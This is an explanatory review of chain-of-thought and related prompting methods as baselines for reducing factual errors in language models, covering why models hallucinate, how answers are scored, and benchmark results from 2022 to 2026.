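# Chain-of-thought, chain-of-verification and chain-of-note prompting as baselines for reducing factual errors in language models

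## Factual errors and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) until it predicts the next word well. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model writes fluently on almost any subject, but some of what it writes is false. Researchers call a plausible statement a factual error or hallucination if it is false or if the source they check it against doesn't support it.

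One easy way to reduce factual errors is to change the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, without changing the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers at Google introduced in 2022, has the model write out reasoning steps before its answer. Chain-of-verification, published by a group at Meta in 2023, has it draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer those questions and revise. Chain-of-note, from Tencent's AI lab in the same year, has it write a note on each document that a search system has fetched. All three now serve as baselines, established methods that researchers compare new ones against. Whether a method can help with a given error depends on what caused the error, and any measured improvement depends on how researchers score the answers.

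### Why a text predictor states falsehoods

The computer scientist Adam Kalai asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors statistically by comparing writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones.

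Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random. A language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any model whose training text contains no errors,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

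Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. δ is usually small after ordinary training on text. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Nothing about a name predicts a date, so for birthdays missing from the training text the sorting error rate is near one half, and the bound on the writing error rate climbs towards one. Spelling, by contrast, has patterns that a model can learn, so models rarely misspell. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly, and the first stage of training optimises prediction.

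*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a link between a model's error rate on arbitrary facts and the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The link comes from Good–Turing estimation, which uses the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. Kalai and Vempala note that the argument gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of books and articles, though models have been notorious for inventing those.

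Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that tuning models to do well on such tests teaches them to guess.

### Four ways an answer goes wrong

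The birthday case is a fact that the model never learned. A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it, and both failures produce a wrong answer. To tell them apart, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question at that point. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction (where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk). They ran every question eight times. They counted a fact as stored if most gradable answers were right on either passage task, and as known only if most were right on each of the four questions.

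The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but still failed to recall between a quarter and a third when answering directly. Storage improved greatly with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

Models again did worst on rare facts, mainly in recalling them rather than storing them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, against 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. This is consistent with the birthday argument, which concerns a different kind of rare fact. A model may retain nothing usable from a date that a single web page mentions once. But a fact from a little-read Wikipedia article probably appears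 several times in the training data, because other sites copy Wikipedia, so the model stores it but has trouble recalling it. For the same reason, the 95–98% figure is probably too high for subjects more obscure than Wikipedia's.

A third failure is to recall the right facts but combine them wrongly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) makes test questions harder by replacing a name with a description, so that "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". A model may have both facts it needs and still answer Tokyo, where Ono was born. A document in the prompt can also mislead a model. For example, if the prompt includes an article about Lennon's apartment building, the model may answer New York.

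Prompting can help with some of these failures more than others. Rewording a prompt cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, so without outside documents the best outcome is that the model declines to answer. If the model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, a different prompt may help it do so. Chain-of-thought suits errors in which the model combines facts incorrectly, and chain-of-note suits errors caused by misleading documents.

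### Prompts, documents and the use of a baseline

Vanilla prompting asks the model for an answer with no added steps. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the question, while a few-shot prompt starts with a few worked examples to show the model what kind of answer to give. Either kind can include documents or be closed-book, which means the model has only its parametric knowledge (whatever it can produce from its trained weights). In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches passages that look relevant and places them in the prompt above the question.

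A method's score is hard to interpret without baselines. If a new technique gets 60% of questions right, readers also need the same model's scores on the same questions with vanilla prompting and with an older technique. Comparing with vanilla prompting shows whether the extra steps make a difference, and comparing with the older technique helps show whether those particular steps were needed or whether any scheme that makes the model write more would have done as well. Both comparisons depend on accurate scoring.

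### Scoring an answer

Studies in this area repeatedly use four question sets. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, with answers marked in Wikipedia pages. TriviaQA contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts, with documents that contain the answers. WebQuestions takes its questions from Google's search suggestions and its answers from Freebase, a database of facts. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has short questions with a single answer. Google later cleaned and rebalanced it into a 1,000-question version called SimpleQA Verified.

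Older scoring rules for such sets compare strings. Exact match gives one point if the answer is identical to an accepted answer after the scorer removes differences in case, punctuation and articles, and zero otherwise. Substring accuracy gives the point if an accepted answer appears anywhere in the output. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model returned. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. For short answers, the items are usually words.

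One question in the FACTS set is who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, and the accepted answer is "Tommy Morgan". Suppose one model replies "Tommy Morgan" and another replies "The session musician Tommy Morgan played the harmonica on that theme", which is nine words without the articles.

| Measure | Short answer | Wordy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 |
| Substring accuracy | 1 | 1 |
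| Precision (words) | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| Recall (words) | 1 | 1 |
| F1 (words) | 1 | 0.36 |

Both answers are correct, but exact match gives the second one no credit. This is a serious problem for the prompting schemes because they all make the model write more. Unless the experimenter extracts the final answer before scoring, a scheme can lose points for its format even as its facts improve. Substring accuracy has the opposite problem of being too lenient, since a reply that listed five harmonica players would count as correct if Morgan was one of them.

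When the right answer is a list, the scorer counts items instead of words. If a model is asked to name the four Beatles and returns three of them plus two other musicians, its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.67.

Longer texts, such as biographies, are seldom wholly right or wholly wrong, so they need a finer measure. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) breaks a text into statements that each carry one piece of information and reports the share that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports. O'Connor (2025), in the lecture slides *Factuality*, reproduces the paper's example of two biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan. ChatGPT's biography scored 66.7%. The one from StableLM, an open model of the time, wrongly described her as a filmmaker who had co-created *General Hospital* and scored 10.0%. An all-or-nothing grade would have given both zero. FActScore measures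 only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

The rejection rate is the share of questions that a model declines to answer. It should be reported with any accuracy figure, because a prompt can change it substantially without changing what the model has stored. On Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% when given the questions alone. When Epoch AI added a short instruction that wrong guesses carried no penalty, the average rejection rate across the models it re-tested fell from 15% to under 1%. A prompting scheme that makes a model more cautious can instead raise the rejection rate, which reduces false answers without adding correct ones.

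### Giving fewer errors and spotting them

Researchers use the phrase "reducing hallucination" for two tasks. In the first, the model answers questions, and the aim is fewer false answers. In the second, the model reads a finished text and identifies which statements are false, as on FELM, a benchmark of ChatGPT responses in which human annotators marked the errors. Precision and recall have different meanings in the two tasks. In the second, precision is the share of flagged statements that are false, and recall is the share of false statements that the model flags. A model that flags every statement has perfect recall, so recall alone doesn't show whether a model can tell false statements from true ones.

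A model that is good at judging statements isn't necessarily good at producing accurate ones. The inequality in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* implies that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than judging them. Calderon and colleagues found a related gap. Most of the models they tested did worse on reverse questions (such as which band first played at the Boardwalk) than on direct ones when they had to produce the name, but about as well or better when they could choose it from four options. So a high score for spotting errors on a benchmark like FELM isn't evidence that the same prompt makes a model's own answers more accurate, which has to be tested separately.

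### The models of 2023 and the scores of today

Much of the evidence on the three schemes comes from models that are now old. In these papers, "ChatGPT" usually means gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind OpenAI's free chatbot. OpenAI opened it to developers in March 2023, the same month it released GPT-4, a larger and more accurate successor. Vicuna was an open model from that spring. Academic researchers made it by further training Meta's LLaMA on some 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Its common versions had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 results suggest that models of that size lacked many of the facts that experimenters asked them for, and that no prompt could have changed that. None of these three models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

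In 2023, human graders gave ChatGPT's biographies a FActScore of 58%. The *FActScore* paper ranked GPT-4 and ChatGPT above the public models it covered, with Vicuna among the best of the public models. On slides showing the paper's results, O'Connor notes that scores are "much higher now".

By December 2025, Cheng and colleagues had compared 15 models on several kinds of factual task. Their closed-book test has 2,104 questions that reflect what users look up. They kept only questions that five strong open-weight models had all failed. Their search test uses different questions and gives each model the same search engine.

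| Model | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: declined | Closed-book: correct when attempted | With search: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 35.5% | 73.2% |
| o4 mini | 20.4% | 10.5% | 22.9% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% | 67.9% |

The two small OpenAI models at the bottom show why accuracy alone is misleading. o4 mini got more questions right than GPT-5 mini, but it answered about 69% of all questions incorrectly, against about 16% for GPT-5 mini, which mostly declined to answer. The low figures are partly due to the selection of hard questions, and they do not mean that these models fail on most of what people ask. SimpleQA allows a rough comparison with 2023, since its questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. On SimpleQA Verified, Google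 DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs a closed-book benchmark whose net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. When it launched in November 2025, the few best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions which had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Its published figures work out at roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly.

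## Chain-of-thought: reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a change to the examples in a few-shot prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of reasoning between the question and answer in each example. Models tend to continue in the format of their prompt, so they wrote similar reasoning for the new question before answering it. Eight handwritten arithmetic examples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

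A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then sent back the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the first suitable item in the reply as the answer. This second call avoids the problem of scoring wordy answers because it leaves only the short reply to score. On GSM8K, the method raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples with reasoning raised it to 48.7%, but someone has to write them for each kind of question.

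The table below shows shortened prompts. The pear example comes from Wei and colleagues, and *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the question about the president.

| Prompt | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Vanilla few-shot | Would a pear sink in water? No. Who is the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961? |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Would a pear sink in water? A pear is less dense than water, so it floats. The answer is no. Who is the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961? |
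| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Who is the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961? Let's think step by step. |

### What the written steps add

Call the prompt x, the reasoning c and the answer y. The model first samples c from p(c|x), the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of the prompt. It then samples y from p(y|x,c), its probabilities for the answer once the reasoning is part of the text. (*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the same notation for models that reason without a special prompt.) Summing over every reasoning text the model might write gives the overall chance of an answer:

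p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(y|x,c)

In vanilla prompting, c is empty. Because the two prompts differ, the same model can assign quite different probabilities to the same answer.

Reasoning before the answer adds computation, because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it writes. It also adds context, because everything the model has written becomes input for what it writes next. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects on maths problems. When the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed before answering, it did about as well as with standard prompting, so extra computation alone was not enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which counts against the idea that the examples merely help the model recall relevant knowledge. But school maths requires little recall of facts, so this is weak evidence about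 factual questions.

The reasoning cannot add outside evidence, because it comes from the same parameters as the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that when a chain of thought failed on factual questions, its logic was generally sound but its facts were wrong. They had text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, turn doubtful steps into questions, then looked up the answers with a search system and rewrote the steps. On 1,000 questions that require combining facts, this method reached 33.6% accuracy, compared with 27.7% for chain-of-thought with a majority vote over five attempts and no search.

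The question about the president shows how steps can help. It requires two facts, or "hops", and names neither person. With vanilla prompting, the model has to identify Barack Obama and recall his wife before it writes its first word. With chain-of-thought, it can first write that the president born on that date is Barack Obama, which leaves the much easier question of who his wife is. Suppose, for illustration, that it gets the president right 90% of the time and then names Michelle Obama 99% of the time. It answers correctly in about 89% of attempts. If it managed only 60% when answering directly, the steps would add 29 percentage points. The first step can also go wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the chain of thought names John Kennedy as the president, so it gives the wrong answer, Jacqueline Kennedy, even though the rest of the reasoning is sound.

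Chain-of-thought cannot split a one-hop question into simpler parts, and the reasoning it adds can introduce errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, give the example of a language model that said Nokia announced the 3510 phone in October, when the correct date was March 2002. Suppose a prompt tells the model to think step by step, and it writes that Nokia usually announced its cheaper phones in the autumn. This claim is made up, but once it is in the text it makes October a more likely answer. If the model is right 60% of the time without such a claim, but makes one up in 30% of attempts and is then right only 10% of the time, its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. *HalluWorld* (2026) reports that extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%, perhaps because it gave the model more room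 to invent intermediate states.

### How an early error grows

Training teaches a language model to continue a text coherently, so once it has written a false statement, it becomes more likely to support that statement and less likely to retract it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this as an effect of association, in which a wrong phrase in the text strengthens the link to a false answer, as when a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely.

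Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured the effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime
- whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college
- whether a list of 12 flights connects one city to another.

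Without a chain-of-thought prompt, both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time and justified the answer afterwards. GPT-4, for instance, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. Zhang and colleagues then asked the model about the false claim alone in a new session, in this case whether 13 divides 9,677. If the model now rejected the claim, they counted the original claim as a snowballed error, because the model could identify the mistake.

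| Average over the three sets | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, vanilla prompt | 60.1% | 83.4% |
| Of these, errors the model recognised when asked separately | 67.4% | 87.0% |
| Wrong answers with "Let's think step by step" | 9.4% | 3.9% |

So most of the false justifications arose because the models committed to an answer too early, not because they lacked knowledge. Chain-of-thought helped a great deal by postponing that commitment. Every question about primes had the answer "yes" and every other question had the answer "no", so a prompt could in principle raise the score just by making one answer more common. That seems unlikely to explain the improvement, since the prompt would have to make "yes" more common for primes and "no" more common for the other sets. A more serious limit is that Zhang and colleagues chose questions that no model of this kind should be able to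 answer in one step, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to questions such as who played harmonica on a theme tune.

Errors can also still snowball with chain-of-thought, because the model can make a mistake in its reasoning and carry it into later steps. On one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were two, and the invented flight appeared in its later steps. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, 55 of which contained snowballed errors. ChatGPT gave 141 wrong answers, and 123 contained them.

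Li and colleagues looked at the same tendency by giving ChatGPT pairs of sentence openings that differed by one word. When the opening suggested keeping US tax records for "at least" seven years, ChatGPT explained that this allowed for audits. It gave much the same explanation for "at most" seven years. These few chosen examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that one word may be enough to lead a model into error. Written reasoning can also make errors harder to catch. According to *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), earlier research found that standard automatic detectors did worse on chain-of-thought text than on direct answers.

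### Which questions gain

Chain-of-thought prompting helps most on questions that need calculation or formal logic. On questions that combine several facts, it helps in some tests but not in others, and it helps little on questions about a single fact.

The broadest evidence comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without. They consider even this small difference generous, because chain-of-thought uses more computation. A fair comparison would let the direct method use as much, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

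They also ran their own tests on 14 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with 20 question sets. With zero-shot prompts, average accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% on maths, from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions, and from 73.3% to 77.5% on knowledge questions. The knowledge questions included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose subjects range from law to mathematics. Little of the gain on MMLU can have come from better recall of facts, because as much as 95% of it came from questions where either the question or the response contained an equals sign.

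The president example suggests that chain-of-thought should help with questions that combine facts. Sprague and colleagues included StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated steps, like the one about the pear. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy on it for 11 of the 14 models. Mistral 7B rose from 55.8% to 66.1%, but GPT-4o slipped from 85.5% to 84.5%. Another set, MuSiQue, asks for short answers that take several steps to reach. The 14 models averaged 63.5% on it with direct answers and 62.4% with chain-of-thought. GPT-4o gained about three points, while Qwen 2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, lost almost thirteen. Such high scores suggest that the prompt included the source paragraphs, in which case MuSiQue tested reading more than recall.

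Sprague and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way written steps help a model carry out a long series of operations and keep track of the results. A StrategyQA question may have several steps, but each one is simple, so writing them out helps less. A strong model may well be able to combine two familiar facts without writing anything down.

### Single claims and long answers

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested factual knowledge more directly in *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, using a benchmark they built called Pinocchio. It has 20,713 questions rewritten from claims in fact-checking datasets, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "not sure enough". They tried four prompts on several models from 2022 and 2023. The table gives accuracy and then F1, both in per cent. F1 is averaged over the three possible answers, so a model can't score well by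 favouring the most common one.

| Prompt | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 31.8 / 29.6 | 33.2 / 33.6 | 42.6 / 35.6 | 46.9 / 44.3 |
| Zero-shot, chain-of-thought | 22.3 / 24.9 | 34.2 / 32.9 | 44.0 / 36.9 | 46.8 / 44.4 |
| Few-shot | 36.8 / 28.6 | 35.5 / 34.8 | 47.0 / 38.6 | 47.2 / 44.7 |
| Few-shot, chain-of-thought | 35.3 / 31.4 | 48.5 / 40.6 | 47.0 / 42.5 | 47.1 / 45.7 |

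For ChatGPT, the choice of prompt made almost no difference. Vicuna-7B gained 13 points of accuracy from adding reasoning to its worked examples, which put it ahead of ChatGPT, though it probably hadn't become the better informed of the two. A program that always answered "no" would score 41.4% on Pinocchio, so a model can gain a lot of accuracy just by changing how often it gives each of the three answers. Vicuna-7B's F1 rose by only about six points and stayed below ChatGPT's. Some of that F1 gain may be a real improvement in judging claims, and some may come from learning the format.

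Pinocchio also shows that complicated claims remain harder than simple ones even with chain-of-thought. With reasoning in the worked examples, ChatGPT's F1 was 51.3% on claims that rest on one fact and 45.2% on claims that rest on the most facts. For claims that draw on tables as well as text, it fell from 40.6% to 30.2%, though the hardest group had only about 40 questions. On a sample of 1,400 questions, accuracy was lower with three worked examples that used complex reasoning (40.0%) than with three ordinary ones (43.3%).

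A model has more chances to be wrong when it writes an answer of several sentences than when it chooses between three labels. Li and colleagues tested prompts for these longer answers with HaluEval 2.0, a set of questions on which ChatGPT's answers tended to vary between attempts. They used 1,000 questions from five domains. GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each response and judged them, and its judgements matched those of human annotators more than 90% of the time. The table gives ChatGPT's results as simple averages over the domains. The last row is for vanilla prompting with two web search results added.

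| Prompt for ChatGPT | Responses with at least one false statement | Average share of statements that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 46.6% | 13.8% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 44.5% | 13.1% |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| Vanilla with search results | 30.8% | 13.1% |

The zero-shot prompt lowered the share of false statements in all five domains, but by at most about 1.2 points. With roughly 200 questions in each domain, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The few-shot prompt had larger effects in both directions. In biomedicine, the share of responses with a false statement fell from 48.8% to 39.0%. In education, it rose from 53.4% to 57.8%, and the share of false statements rose from 17.2% to 25.2%.

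The two measures can disagree because they treat length differently. A short response has fewer chances to contain an error, but each error makes up a larger share of it. Li and colleagues noticed this when comparing models, and it may explain why the few-shot prompt improved one average and worsened the other. If so, part of the apparent benefit came from ChatGPT saying less. Search results, which do bring in outside evidence, had a much bigger effect on the number of responses with an error.

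### Model size and training

In 2022, chain-of-thought seemed to help only very large models. Wei and colleagues found gains only at around 100 billion parameters, and smaller models did worse than with standard prompting because their reasoning was fluent but illogical. Even large models gained almost nothing, or lost accuracy, on single-step maths problems.

By 2024, a model no longer had to be large to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, it raised the MMLU score of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from 67.5% to 72.6%, a bigger gain than the 70-billion version's, which went from 83.2% to 85.0%. Developers had by then started to include a lot of step-by-step reasoning in the later stages of training, which is probably why small models could benefit from the prompting.

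Pinocchio shows the effect of training more clearly, since LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B are the same size and differ only in Vicuna's further training on conversations. "Let's think step by step" lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy by more than nine points and raised Vicuna-7B's by one. Hu and colleagues read the outputs and found that models without such training tended to digress into related matters and then give the wrong label. The ability to follow the instruction therefore matters, but so does size, since the larger Vicuna was more accurate than the smaller one with three of the four prompts.

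### What counts as a direct answer

All these gains are measured against the score for vanilla prompting, which can change greatly with the phrase used to extract the answer. Kojima and colleagues tested two such phrases on StrategyQA. With one, vanilla prompting scored 12.7% and chain-of-thought 54.8%, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the other, vanilla prompting scored 54.3% and chain-of-thought 52.3%, a loss of two points. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the 12.7% must mostly reflect replies in the wrong format.

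Newer chat models raise the opposite problem, since they often reason when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" condition. They then tested 36 models. The 29 with open weights were told to show no working but still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate model, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought when the baseline only requested a direct answer, and 16.0 points when the baseline forced one. Switching between these baselines also changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models.

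This affects the older results to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues could see that the answer came first, and Sprague and colleagues checked where in the output it appeared. But the vanilla zero-shot prompt in Pinocchio asked for supporting evidence along with the answer, and Li and colleagues let ChatGPT respond freely. In both cases the baseline may already have contained some reasoning, so the tiny gains for ChatGPT could understate the effect of reasoning compared with a bare answer. They are still a fair guide to what a user would have gained in 2023 by adding "Let's think step by step" to an ordinary factual question. That comparison is often no longer possible for the most capable models of late 2026 because users can't switch the reasoning off, as Ariel and colleagues point out.

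## What written reasoning does to the recall of facts

Writing out the first step helps a model answer a two-step question, such as who was the spouse of the president born on a given date. A question about a single fact, such as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, has no intermediate step to work out. Chain-of-thought prompts did little for such questions on the models of 2023, but reasoning models answer them better when they reason first. Three papers from early 2026 investigated why.

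### The same model with reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. Users can switch reasoning on or off in all three, so the comparison holds each model's stored knowledge constant. They tested the models on SimpleQA Verified and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. They picked four templates whose answers are hard to guess: a work's author, a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer and an artist's record label.

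They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n samples are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the sample are all wrong. For k = 1 the formula gives c/n, which is ordinary accuracy.

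Pass@k with a large k shows whether the model can produce an answer at all. Suppose that reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 60% per attempt. Accuracy doubles, but pass@100 is practically 100% either way, because the model would usually find the answer within a few attempts even without reasoning. Now suppose that reasoning raises the chance from 0.1% to 2%. Accuracy hardly changes, but pass@100 rises from about 10% to 87%.

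Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. So reasoning produced answers that the models almost never gave directly.

A high pass@100 could also come from luck, since a model that varies its guesses will sometimes hit the right year. The choice of templates makes this unlikely for EntityQuestions. Calderon and colleagues also found, on their own questions, that models trained to reason gave right answers more consistently with reasoning on, whereas more varied guessing would make right answers less consistent.

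The gain also does not seem to come from splitting questions into parts. In SimpleQA Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions take one step, and the gain was no larger on questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning. This estimate is rough because there were few such questions.

### Extra computation

Reasoning gives the model more computation before it answers. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model then answered as if it had written that text itself.

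| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy with one attempt | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. Even so, the meaningless filler seems to have produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. It did less well on pass@k, where no length of filler matched real reasoning.

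The length of the filler text affects recall. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the model might simply work better in reasoning mode, whatever the text, because its developers trained it more in that mode. They kept reasoning mode on but wrote "Let me think." only once, and the model did worse than when the phrase was repeated. On SimpleQA Verified, pass@k tended to improve with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and fell from about 4,000 onwards.

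One of their examples is the question about Pennington. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. The model also answered 2018 with the repeated phrase, but gave a wrong year with the single phrase.

These results differ from those of Wei and colleagues, who found in 2022 that writing a row of dots before the answer did not help with maths problems. The tasks are different, but training is probably the main reason. Reasoning models are trained extensively to write long texts before they answer, and they may have learned to use the extra computation regardless of which words they write. ChatGPT and Vicuna had no such training, so if chain-of-thought improves their recall, it is probably because of the content of the reasoning.

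### Related facts

When a model reasons about a one-step question, it mostly lists possible answers, describes searches it would run and recalls facts about the subject. It rarely deduces anything. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the recalled facts make the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. The idea comes from spreading activation in psychology, in which thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to bring to mind.

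They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash in four steps:

1. A second model extracted the facts stated in the reasoning.
2. Another pass removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. A further pass removed any fact that gave away the answer, whether the correct one or the one that the model had been about to give.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt.

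For comparison, they replaced the facts in the last step with a sentence saying that the context held no factual information, repeated to the same length. The facts worked much better than this filler, and a short list of them recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. Results improved further when the list replaced the reasoning but reasoning mode stayed on. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far less text.

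For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. After the filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth, the model still got the answer from the other facts. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

Some facts that passed the filter still mentioned the right answer in a different context, so they may have hinted at it. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. This reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still did considerably better than filler.

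Factual priming matters more for chain-of-thought prompting than the extra computation does, because the list of facts worked as ordinary prompt text with reasoning turned off. A model without special training could in principle benefit in the same way if "Let's think step by step" led it to write down relevant facts.

### Invented facts on the way to the answer

The recalled facts come from the model itself and may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact in 100 reasoning texts per question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. A manual check of 20 of its verdicts found no mistakes. They excluded texts that stated no facts or contained facts the search couldn't confirm or refute, and divided the rest into those with at least one false fact and those with none.

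| Answers that were correct | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All recalled facts true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one recalled fact false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

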